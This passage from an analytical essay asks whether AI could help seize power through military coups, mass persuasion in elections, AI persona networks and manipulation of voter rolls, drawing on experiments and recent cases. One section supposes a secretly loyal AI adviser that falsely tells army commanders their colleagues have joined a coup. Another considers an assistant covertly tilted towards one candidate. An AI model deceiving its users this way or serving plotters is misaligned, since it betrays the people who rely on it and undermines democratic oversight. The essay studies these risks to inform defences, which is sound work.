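The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties half-heartedly. On 19 February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027, according to *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026). A separate seven-year sentence, mainly for obstructing arrest, is final. In the drone case, the appeal court cut Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. Five military commanders received sentences of between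 9 and 18 years in September.

Yoon had the rank, the legal authority and the first broadcast, but his officers did not expect each other to see the coup through, probably partly because it was planned in secret. Although a plot that few people know about is hard to expose, almost nobody has committed to it when it starts, and the officers who receive the orders have to work out on the spot whether the orders are legal and whether anyone else is obeying. AI planners would let a plot stay small for longer, but these officers would still not have committed to it beforehand.

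The vote worked much like a captured radio station. It was public, it came from a body with clear legal authority, and every officer knew that the others had seen it. The commanders' sentences may also make officers less willing to join the next attempt. If the payoff for joining a failed coup in the earlier calculation drops from −4 to −8, an officer needs to be 80% sure of success before joining, up from 67%.

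### Would better planning have saved failed coups?

Competent AI planners would be a serious danger if bad plans were the usual reason coups fail. Well-known failures give mixed evidence on this. The first four cases in the table draw on Orbach's account, and the judgments in the last column are rough.

| Failed coup | What decided it | Would a better plan have saved it? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 1936 | The emperor ordered the army to suppress it. | Very unlikely. The plotters claimed to act for the emperor, who opposed them. |
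| Germany, July 1944 | Hitler survived the bomb, and the plotters did not take over the radio stations. | Possibly, but both sides believed that soldiers would not turn on Hitler while he lived. |
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | The leaders came to believe that their troops would disobey, and cancelled an attack on the parliament. | Possibly. They had more force than their opponents and lost confidence in it. |
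| Turkey, July 2016 | President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. | Possibly, but the plotters did take a major television station, and it did not help them. |
| South Korea, December 2024 | Officers stalled, and the Assembly voted. | Unlikely. The plotters had identified the Assembly as the obstacle and sent troops there. |
| Benin, December 2025 | The presidential guard and foreign forces intervened. | Unlikely, unless the plotters had enough support to deter both. |

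A shortage of ideas was not clearly the main problem in any of the six cases. Advice might have helped most in 1991, but even then the leaders needed to know whether their soldiers would obey, and it is not obvious that anyone could have told them. A very good planner might have advised the Japanese and South Korean plotters not to start, which would have been useful but would not have made their coups succeed.

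The six cases are a biased sample because all of them got as far as an attempt. Planning and secrecy probably matter more among the 281 conspiracies in the Cline Center's data, many of which may have failed because someone talked or the plotters could not agree. AI could help such plotters by doing the staff work, so that fewer people had to know about the plot. Some of those plots would then become attempts, but their leaders would still face officers with the same doubts as those in the six cases.

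### What AI could add to each function

Much of the planning for a coup is ordinary staff work, such as estimating how long things take or checking a plan for contradictions. Roughly human-level AI could help with this, and a plotter with few trustworthy colleagues would gain most. The hard part is judging how particular commanders will react to an event that none of them has experienced.

Davidson expects AI to acquire this sort of strategic skill later than coding or mathematics. The training data for a coup planner would be poor. The Cline Center's list has 1,161 entries over eighty years, from very different countries, and the records rarely include what the undecided officers were thinking. As of late 2026, AI still does badly at much simpler open-ended planning.

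Drafting the announcement is also human-level work, and existing models could do it. But plotters need officers to believe that other officers believe them, which depends heavily on who is speaking and little on how well the announcement is written. Experiments in which AI changes strangers' political opinions are weak evidence that it could persuade officers in this way, because an officer can change sides during a coup without changing their opinion of the government.

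The difficulty of the task also depends on the defenders, because they can reply. Orbach argues that plotters can no longer monopolise the news in a country with many channels and social media, so both sides have to compete to be believed, knowing that they can't silence each other. AI makes both sides faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) advises American officials to treat information as a battlefield during a coup, because perceptions can drive outcomes and AI enhances and spreads false claims. It also warns that if foreign governments declare too early that a coup has taken place, they may help a shaky attempt succeed.

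A forged video of a general endorsing the coup works only until the general denies it, which takes minutes if the general has not been detained. If forgeries become common, officers may stop believing any announcement, including true ones, and will then tend to do whatever they would have done without news. In a coup from below, that means staying in barracks, which helps the government. In a self-coup, the orders come down the normal chain of command, so officers who doubt the news may keep following them, which could help the leader. If the soldiers in Seoul had doubted that the Assembly had voted, more of them might have carried on.

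Plotters could use surveillance to find unhappy officers, but the government has the personnel files and the security services, so better surveillance tools probably favour the government, at least until the plotters include the people who run those services. Administration matters little in the first days of a coup. Soldiers still do the enforcing, unless machines replace them.

### An adviser that every officer consults

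AI could matter much more if officers themselves relied on it. Forethought points out that secretly loyal AI systems could give their owner's opponents misleading advice on strategy. If commanders throughout an army all consulted the same AI adviser on the night of a coup, it could tell each of them that the others had already joined.

Writing that message takes no great intelligence. Whether it works depends on how far officers trust the adviser. An officer who gives the coup a 20% chance of winning, and who will join only if that chance reaches two-thirds, has to move from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 2 to 1. To do so, the officer must consider the adviser's report eight times as likely if the coup is winning as if it is failing. That is a lot of trust, though people place it in a reliable instrument. If the officer then rings a colleague who has noticed nothing unusual, and that answer is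 three times as likely when the coup is failing, the odds fall to 2 to 3, or 40%, and the officer stays loyal. A single phone call can therefore undo the deception, provided that people still make such calls and the lines work.

The more worrying case is one in which officers know that all their colleagues use the same adviser and usually follow it. Its message then works like a broadcast, because each officer expects the others to act on it. An officer who suspects that the message is false might still join, reasonably assuming that everyone else is about to. Officers' decisions then depend on how much they think the others trust the adviser. If they know that their colleagues consider it unreliable, it has little influence even on those who privately believe it.

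The scenario therefore presupposes several things besides a competent model:

- The army has given one system to nearly every command that matters, including any force meant to counterbalance the others. Forethought recommends that governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers, and two advisers that contradict each other would reveal that something was wrong.
- The adviser has access to current reports on other units. Otherwise an officer has no reason to think it knows who has joined.
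- Someone has made it loyal to the plotters, and the army's inspectors have not noticed. In April 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent AI system without being caught, but expected it to become much easier once AI does most of the work of developing AI.

A head of state might not need secrecy. A president could openly insist that the army's AI pass on only the official account of events, and present this as a defence against foreign disinformation. Human-level or weaker AI would be enough. Such a filter would have been useful to Yoon, though officers could also have learned of the Assembly's vote from their phones.

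### What this route requires

Roughly human-level AI can help with the staff work and messages of a conventional coup, and today's systems can already do part of this, but it cannot replace the soldiers. To win the contest over what officers believe, against defenders with comparable AI, plotters would need either superhuman persuasion or control of an information source that most of the officer corps already trusts. Controlling a trusted source requires a less capable model and seems the more realistic danger.

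The main obstacle to a military coup is getting commanders and their troops to act before they know who will win. South Korea's six-hour period of martial law in December 2024 showed that being commander-in-chief does not guarantee that they will.

The verdict would change if an army made one AI system its commanders' main source of information on where other units are and whose orders those units are following, and if commanders in exercises acted on that information without contacting each other. Procurement records would show whether an army had given a system this role. To test whether commanders would act on it alone, the army could feed the system a false report during an exercise and count how many officers call each other to check.

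## Winning votes through AI persuasion

AI persuasion is much better suited to changing an election result than to helping a coup. Changing an election result means persuading a small share of a very large number of strangers over months, and AI can hold many conversations at once without needing an existing relationship with any of them. Coup plotters have only hours to convince a few hundred officers who know one another.

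Legal campaigns also try to win votes, but persuasion becomes election subversion when it relies on manipulation, such as invented facts or people. Honest and dishonest persuaders can use the same models, so experiments on either kind of persuasion are relevant. These experiments cover only how people vote, not voter rolls, vote counting or certification.

### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A typical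 conversation moved opinion by about 9 points. The table shows how much each change to the AI added.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same, for leading commercial models | 0.6 |
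| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its training and instructions did. Selecting the most persuasive replies raised the effect of one small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wanted a persuasive AI would therefore not need the cooperation of a leading AI company.

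The AI became less accurate as it became more persuasive. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed, and that about 30% of its claims would be false. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

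*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatting with an AI changes support for real candidates. Two months before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of ordinary advertisements in 2016 and 2020. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, around their 2025 elections, voters who opposed the AI's candidate moved by about 10 points.

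A person who moves from 20 to 30 on the 100-point scale will probably still vote the same way, so Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote that day. In the United States, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris AI, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 after one with the pro-Trump AI. In Canada, the increases were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. An AI that argued for Poilievre without using facts raised his share by only 2.5 points.

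The strongest experiments of 2026 compare AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In text chats, the debaters moved strangers' opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. AI also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points. None of the 275 people in the paper's first two studies did better than the AI average.

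By the definition given earlier, AI is already superhuman at persuading strangers in writing, but its advantage comes from speed. The AI wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

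Voting also requires people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. AI may therefore be more useful for getting supporters to the polls than experiments on opinion suggest. Lin and colleagues found some sign of this in the United States, where an AI that backed a candidate raised the stated likelihood of voting among that candidate's supporters by about 2.5 points. However, signing a petition and saying that one will vote are both easier than voting.

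### What human campaigns achieve

Real campaigns change far fewer minds than these figures imply. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) covers 49 field experiments on mail, phone calls, advertising and doorstep visits in American campaigns. Its best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in general elections is zero. From the earlier studies they pooled, Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that contact in the last two months before an election persuades one voter in 800, and at most one in 175. Contact long before the election did change minds, but the effect faded before polling day.

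Kalla and Broockman explain this by party loyalty and competing information. By the last weeks of a campaign, voters have heard the arguments they care to hear, and most choose by party. Campaigns had clear effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels give voters less guidance. If this explanation is right, AI's advantage may shrink close to a general election, because AI persuades mainly by supplying information. The American results fit this fairly well, since voters already knew Harris and Trump very well. The Canadian and Polish results fit it less well, and Kalla and Broockman's evidence comes only from the United States.

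Professional canvassers moved policy opinions by 6.9 points in the 2026 experiment, yet canvassing in real general elections wins almost no votes. The experimental setting evidently overstates how persuasive humans are in real campaigns, and it probably overstates AI's persuasiveness too. AI was about 1.9 times as effective as the canvassers in the experiment. If that ratio also held in real campaigns, AI would persuade about one voter in 430 on Kalla and Broockman's best guess, or one in 94 on their most optimistic figure. This estimate is crude, because changing a policy opinion is different from changing a choice of candidate, but I would trust it more than a figure taken directly from a paid survey.

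Some campaigns do much better than average by finding the voters they can persuade. In Kalla and Broockman (2017), *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to learn which groups these were. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. AI could make such experiments cheaper, though Kalla and Broockman found persuadable groups only in some elections.

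### From a conversation to a result

Suppose 1,000,000 people vote and AI reaches 20% of them, or 200,000. If 3% of those people switch sides, 6,000 switch, and if half of the switches last until polling day, 3,000 votes change. Each changed vote takes one from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the margin moves by 6,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points.

If r is the share of voters reached, s the share of those who switch, and d the share of switches that last, the margin moves by 2rsd. The table changes one share at a time and keeps the other two as they were.

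| Number changed | Low value | Shift in margin | High value | Shift in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached (20%) | 1% | 0.03 points | 50% | 1.5 points |
| Share who switch (3%) | 0.5% | 0.1 points | 10% | 2.0 points |
| Share of switches that last (50%) | 15% | 0.18 points | 100% | 1.2 points |

The three numbers are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the result. Reach matters most because it is the least certain. Its range in the table is fiftyfold, compared with twentyfold for switching and about sevenfold for persistence. Tappin (2025) makes the same point about digital content in general in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*.

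**Reach and attention.** Researchers paid the participants in these experiments, and conversations in the 2026 debating study lasted a median of 14 minutes. At that length, 200,000 conversations would take about 47,000 hours, which a hundred canvassers could supply in sixty eight-hour days if a willing voter were always waiting. AI needs almost none of a persuader's time, so the main limit is how much time voters will give. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found traditional campaigning much easier to scale than persuasion by chatbot. They concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, but that the risk would grow as more people used them.

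**Switching.** The 3% is close to the American results. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, said about one in 25 people changed their voting intention in the United States and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The cruder field estimates above, which already allow for fading, imply that 200,000 contacts would move the margin by 0.09 to 0.43 points.

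**Persistence.** Half is a generous estimate of how much of the effect lasts. In Britain, 36% to 42% remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained among Americans after more than a month, although a direct comparison of the two groups at that point found no significant difference. In the 2026 debating study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Campaigners therefore have to choose between early conversations, whose effects fade, and late ones, which reach voters who have mostly made up their minds.

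**Undecided voters.** If only one voter in ten is open to changing sides, the 200,000 people reached include 20,000 such voters. The AI would have to convert 30% of them to average 3% overall, which is much harder than the average suggests. A campaign that could identify these voters would need far fewer conversations, but would still have to get them to talk to the AI.

**Counter-persuasion.** The other side can use AI as well. If it also reaches 20% of voters and persuades 2.5% of them, with the same persistence, the net shift falls from 0.6 points to 0.1. Defenders can also try to discredit the AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased. A large effect therefore requires better AI, greater reach or an opponent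 who doesn't respond.

A shift of 0.6 points is enough to change the result of some elections. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. At the example's rates, an AI could have reversed that result by reaching about 18,000 voters. But nobody knew beforehand that Florida would be so close, so a manipulator would have had to work in many states at once. Poland's 2025 presidential runoff had a margin of about 1.8 points. To reverse that result, an AI would have had to reach 60% of voters at the example's rates, or 18% if one in ten had switched.

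The calculation leaves out turnout. An extra supporter who votes adds one vote to the margin, half as much as a voter who switches sides, but may be more than twice as easy to find.

### Networks of AI personas

A manipulator could also try to sway voters without asking for fourteen minutes of their time. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of networks of AI personas that coordinate by themselves, join online communities and fabricate agreement. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same message, but Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, expect the new ones to behave more like a coordinated social group.

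AI personas may win votes by making a candidate look more popular, even if no single persona is persuasive. Suppose 80 of an online forum's 200 active members support a candidate. If 100 personas join and all support the candidate, apparent support rises from 40% to 60%, though nobody has changed their mind. Some members may then follow what they take to be the majority, or stop arguing against it. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* calls this synthetic consensus and treats it as the main danger.

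Using AI personas to fake a majority depends more on scale and concealment than on intelligence. Each persona has to pass for an ordinary person on social media, which existing models can do, at least for a while. The operator also needs accounts and has to prevent the platform from connecting them. More personas make the apparent majority bigger but leave more evidence of coordination, and a platform that identifies a few may find the rest. The Max Planck Society therefore recommends looking for statistically unlikely agreement, which would catch personas even if each one were convincing on its own.

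Labelling AI-generated messages might help against false majorities, because messages known to come from machines are not evidence of what people think. Labels would probably do less to counter AI-generated arguments, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive.

We don't know how many votes such a network could move. In their article, Schroeder and colleagues warn about these networks and propose policies, but do not measure an effect on an election. Personas increase r in the formula, perhaps a great deal, but s should be much smaller for a post that someone scrolls past than for a long conversation.

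### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

Researchers disagree about how much stronger AI persuasion can become. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 720 messages from 24 models and found that increases in model size added less and less persuasiveness. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Both results suggest that a competent argument already has most of the persuasive effect that any argument can have.

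If AI beats debaters by delivering more claims per minute, the next limit on its advantage is also how fast people read. A 294-word reply already takes most people more than a minute to read. Larger models alone don't overcome this limit. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation, doubling the estimated 15.9-point maximum would take ten such increases, or ten billion times as much computation.

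The main evidence against a ceiling comes from training. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computation, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why. The method of picking the best reply was also fairly simple, and Hackenburg and colleagues think a version that chose among different strategies could do better. Their much larger experiments also contradict Argyle and colleagues on interaction, since they found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was right about text chats between strangers when he predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general.

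I think a single text conversation probably can't become much more persuasive than it is today, because attention and prior beliefs limit what anyone can do in fifteen minutes. We can infer much less from the experiments about an assistant that someone has consulted every day for two years, which knows its user, has earned some trust and can return to a subject whenever it comes up. We don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or only replace what has faded, and the answer matters more than another point or two of persuasion per conversation.

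### What a landslide would presuppose

Turning a tied election into a 60–40 victory requires 100,000 lasting switches among 1,000,000 voters, with none in the other direction. If AI reached every voter and half of the switches lasted, 20% of voters would have to switch, twice Rand's figure for Canada and Poland. If AI reached only half of the voters, 40% of those it reached would have to switch. Winning over undecided voters would not be enough. If they made up a tenth of the electorate and would otherwise split evenly, winning all of them would move the margin by 10 points, half of the 20 points needed for a 60–40 result.

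A landslide by persuasion alone therefore requires that AI can convert committed supporters of the other side, that it reaches nearly all of them, and that their own party cannot win them back. An even more persuasive AI would meet only the first condition. The other two require something close to control over what voters hear, which is the aim of censorship and state propaganda.

General-purpose chatbots are the most plausible way to get such reach without a censor. Hundreds of millions of people already use them each week, and some ask about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build persuasive AI could gain power because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. A company that tilted its assistant towards one candidate would already have users talking to it, but it would have to hide the tilt from researchers, journalists and its own staff.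 Voters who used a rival's assistant would also get different answers.

### The capability needed

Existing models are persuasive enough to tip a close election, and a small open model with extra training may be too. Running a large network of personas requires, at most, roughly human-level AI. The persuasive skill demonstrated so far would not produce a landslide in a country where the opposition can reply.

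The main limit on winning votes through AI persuasion is the attention of persuadable voters. A manipulator has to reach enough of them, close enough to polling day that the effect lasts until they vote, while opponents compete for their attention too.

This verdict would change if a randomised field experiment in a general election found that AI contact in the last two months of the campaign won clearly more than one vote per hundred people contacted. It would also change if there were evidence that an assistant used by a large part of the electorate favours one candidate. Independent testers could look for this by asking the main assistants the same political questions throughout a campaign, from accounts that resemble those of different kinds of voter.

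## Manipulating election administration

Someone who can't win enough votes may still be able to change which votes count. This depends on officials, who are far fewer than voters. Liberia's 1927 election result required only officials willing to announce it, even though the reported votes far outnumbered the registered voters. Manipulating election administration may therefore require less intelligence and more authority than any other route. If so, people with authority should succeed even with crude tools, and good tools should not make up for a lack of authority.

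### Where officials can alter a result

| Stage | Who must act | Who can block it | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rules and district boundaries | A legislature or boundary commission | Courts, and voters where there is a referendum | Optimising boundaries, drafting rules |
| Voter rolls | Registrars and the agencies that supply their data | Registrars, courts, and voters who notice | Matching databases, drafting challenges in bulk |
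| Polling arrangements | Offices that choose sites, hours and staff | Courts and local councils | Estimating which voters a change would affect |
| Counting | Poll workers and technicians | Party observers and auditors | Attacks on software |
| Certification | Local boards and a national or state authority | Other board members, higher officials, courts | Drafting reports of supposed irregularities |
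| Court challenges | Judges | Higher courts | Legal research, filings in bulk |

Computing helps most with drawing district boundaries, and has for decades. Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, redrew every district in 2011. In 2014 it won two-thirds of the seats with about 45% of the party-list vote. Critics blamed the new map. The government replied that the old districts had become very unequal, which the Constitutional Court had also found. Part of the gap between Fidesz's vote share and seat share came from an electoral system that favours the largest party whatever the map.

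In 2025 Texas Republicans redrew their state's map to try to gain five more seats in the US House of Representatives, and California Democrats responded with a map meant to gain them five. *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Democrats then won the House by 259 seats to 173 in November 2026, a gap far larger than either map was meant to create. Better optimisation might gain a party another seat or two, but a legislature still has to pass the map, which depends on a forecast of how people will vote.

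Manipulating polling arrangements takes even less computing. In Zimbabwe's 2023 election, many polling stations in Harare, where the opposition is strong, opened hours late because they had no ballot papers. The electoral commission blamed court cases that had delayed printing, while the opposition suspected the delay was deliberate. AI could estimate how many votes each party would lose from such a delay, but a commission doesn't need that estimate to deliver ballots late.

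### Two records, one voter?

Voter rolls show most clearly what better software would change. Every election office has to remove people who have died or moved away, so removing names is not suspicious in itself. But it is hard to tell whether two records belong to the same person.

The Interstate Crosscheck Program, a group of American states, compared its members' voter rolls for registrations with the same first name, last name and date of birth. It recommended cancelling the earlier registration if the last four digits of the Social Security number also matched and the middle names were consistent. Indiana told its registrars to cancel registrations based on name and birth date alone. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) found in *One Person, One Vote* that cancelling the earlier registration could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

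Their data are for the 2012 election and cover pairs of records that matched on name and birth date and for which both states had the four digits.

| Which record someone used to vote | Digits match | Digits differ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the one with the earlier date | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the other one | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |

If the digits match, the two records almost certainly belong to one person who registered in two states. Cancelling the earlier record would have stopped 7 apparent double votes and impeded 2,542 single votes, a ratio of 363 to 1. In the 2014 figures, the ratio is 224 to 1. The ratio is high because voters often use the earlier record. Some states record the date a person first registered, while others record the date somebody last changed the entry. A voter who moves away and comes back may also return to an old registration.

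A separate error arises when two people share a name and birth date. If the digits differ, the records belong to different people, and cancelling the earlier one disenfranchises someone else. A registrar who ignored the digits would have impeded another 3,154 votes in 2012, raising the ratio to about 800 to 1. In 65% of all the matched pairs, the registrar could not compare the digits because at least one state did not know them.

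Such coincidences are common because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. A thousand voters with the same name form 499,500 pairs. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days, roughly 23 pairs will share a birth date. With ten thousand voters, nearly 2,300 pairs will. Goel and colleagues estimate that 97% of the pairs of votes nationwide that shared a name and birth date came from two different people.

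The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *The Double Voting Problem* that double voters are unlikely to be caught because too few states compare their rolls or act on the matches. That would be a good objection to an estimate based on prosecutions, but Goel and colleagues used voting records. They put double votes at no more than one in 4,000, and clerical errors in 1.3% of records would explain nearly all of those. The pairs with known digits are not a random sample, but even if double voting were ten times as common as they suggest, the strategy would still impede about 36 votes for each double vote it prevented.

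### Why a manipulator might prefer bad matching

Competent AI could avoid many of these mistakes by comparing addresses, signatures and voting histories, as a careful clerk would with enough time. But a perfectly accurate purge removes no eligible voters, so it can only prevent illegal votes. Anyone who wants to gain more than that needs the purge to wrongly remove more of the other side's supporters than their own.

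Suppose officials wrongly cancel 20,000 registrations before an election in which 1,000,000 people vote. If half of those 20,000 would have voted, and half of these fail to get back on the roll in time, 5,000 votes are lost. If those votes would have split 60–40, the margin moves by 1,000 votes, or 0.1 percentage points. An 80–20 split would move it by 0.3 points, and an even split wouldn't move it at all. Such a purge is very large but has little effect on the margin, and it gives 20,000 people a reason to complain.

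A politician can cite an unchecked list of 20,000 suspicious voter registrations as a reason to distrust the election result, even if the list is inaccurate and officials remove nobody, and careless matching makes the number larger.

### Mass challenges

Some American states let private citizens challenge other people's voter registrations. Before Georgia's Senate runoffs in January 2021, the activist group True the Vote announced challenges to more than 360,000 voters, mostly based on change-of-address records. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that this was not illegal voter intimidation, but found the list thoroughly unreliable. Before the 2024 election, activists in Georgia and elsewhere used a program called EagleAI, which, despite its name, mainly compares voter rolls with other records and helps users prepare challenges. Georgia's county boards rejected most of the challenges they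 received that year.

The Campaign Legal Center (2025), a voting-rights group, lists attempts to purge voter rolls before election day among the coordinated strategies of 2024. The activists said they were doing maintenance that officials had neglected. Either way, the software made challenges easy to produce but gave the activists no power to rule on them. If AI wrote better challenges, the same boards would still decide them.

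Challenges filed with AI could still wear down election offices. At 12 minutes each, 50,000 challenges would take a county's clerks 10,000 hours, or about a year of work for five people. The county could also use AI to sort the challenges, so volume is an advantage mainly against offices with no AI and little money.

### Federal citizenship checks

The federal government has far more data and authority than a group of activists. Its Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements service (SAVE) dates from 1987 and lets agencies check a person's immigration or citizenship status. Friedman and Orey (2026), in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, explain that election offices rarely used it because they had to pay for each query, enter people one at a time and supply an immigration number that they seldom had. In 2025 the government removed the fees, allowed bulk uploads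 and Social Security numbers, and connected more databases, none of which involved a more intelligent system. By October 2025 state voting agencies had submitted more than 46 million queries.

A citizenship check is not in itself election subversion. According to Brookings, many supporters of stricter rules believe that large numbers of noncitizens vote, while opponents see them as a way to suppress votes. The evidence so far suggests that noncitizens on the rolls are very rare. Utah examined more than 2 million records in April 2026 and found 27 noncitizens and 25 probable ones.

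With so few noncitizens to find, even a small error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. A check that wrongly flagged one citizen in 10,000 would flag about 200 citizens in Utah, nearly four times the number of noncitizens it could find. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who supports the checks, told The Washington Times (2026) that 98% accuracy was good for a government program. But the accuracy rate the agency reports to Congress covers only the manual checks that follow a flag. Government records are often out of date for people who became citizens after arriving or who acquired citizenship through a parent.

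Local officials found many such mistakes. In Travis County, Texas, the state had already verified the citizenship of 65 of the 97 people flagged. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, Missouri, received 74 names, and more than half turned out to be citizens. ProPublica's *Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the second form her office looked up bore the initials of a staff member who had helped the man register at his naturalisation ceremony. These counties complained, so their figures probably overstate the usual error rate. The Bipartisan Policy Center examined four jurisdictions and found that at least one in five of the voters SAVE identified as noncitizens were citizens. It concluded that the system performs poorly as the only check of citizenship but is valuable as an initial screen, as Nissenbaum (2026) reports in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*.

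The government has referred too few registrations for investigation to swing many elections. Of 49.5 million registrations checked, it referred about 10,000, or 0.02%, according to PolitiFact. If a fifth of the people referred were citizens, the errors would affect about one registration in 25,000. Stephen Richer, a Republican who used to run voter registration in Maricopa County, Arizona, argues in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program* (2026) that the tool will not greatly affect election administration and might slightly improve the rolls.

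Court rulings and a federal deadline also limited its use before the 2026 midterms. In June a federal judge blocked the expanded system for violating voters' privacy. The Supreme Court suspended that ruling on 25 September while the appeal continues, but federal law forbids systematic removals in the last 90 days before an election, as Votebeat's *Why the Supreme Court's latest pro-Trump ruling is unlikely to affect the 2026 election* (2026) explains. Five weeks before the vote, the search for noncitizens had produced no purge large enough to matter, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). The 90-day limit stopped applying after the election, which the president's party lost. His officials have said they will keep pursuing noncitizen voting and irregularities in 2027, as Nissenbaum (2026) reports in *Trump and his allies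 lost on Election Day*.

### An official who refused

The Justice Department also asked states for their complete voter lists, including sensitive personal data, saying it needed them to enforce federal election law. Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, withheld his state's list, and the department sued him. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case, as Groves (2026) reports in *Judge tosses Trump administration lawsuit seeking Georgia voter data*. The judge held that the Civil Rights Act did not authorise the demand. In *DOJ now 0-26 after judge rejects demand for Georgia voter rolls*, Knutson (2026) counts this as the department's 26th consecutive loss over voter lists. A Democratic election lawyer founded the outlet that published Knutson's article.

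Copying a database takes almost no intelligence. The department had skilled lawyers and the resources of the federal government, but it lacked the legal authority to make an official hand over a file. The refusal kept the data in Georgia until a judge could decide who was right.

Officials can also refuse to accept a sound result. After the November election, Republican members of boards in six Colorado counties declined to certify the count. Colorado law requires only a majority of each board, so the counties certified anyway, and the state made the result final on 27 November. Boulder's Republicans said they could not verify things like the chain of custody or the software, though the member who refused did not claim evidence of wrongdoing. Boulder County's clerk called the refusal a political stunt. Robinson reports that Jefferson County's clerk said neither party had raised concerns about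 whether the outcome was legitimate.

Majority rule on the boards kept a few members from blocking a certification. It would not stop a captured majority from doing so, although higher officials and courts might.

### What courts can undo

Courts make the final decision on disputed elections in many countries, and some have ruled against incumbents. In September 2017 Kenya's Supreme Court annulled President Uhuru Kenyatta's re-election, partly because the electoral commission had not given the court proper access to its computer servers. Court rulings can also be contested. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election after the first round, citing covert manipulation on social media. Defenders of the ruling thought it had protected the election, while critics thought the judges had thrown out millions of votes on evidence the public could barely examine.

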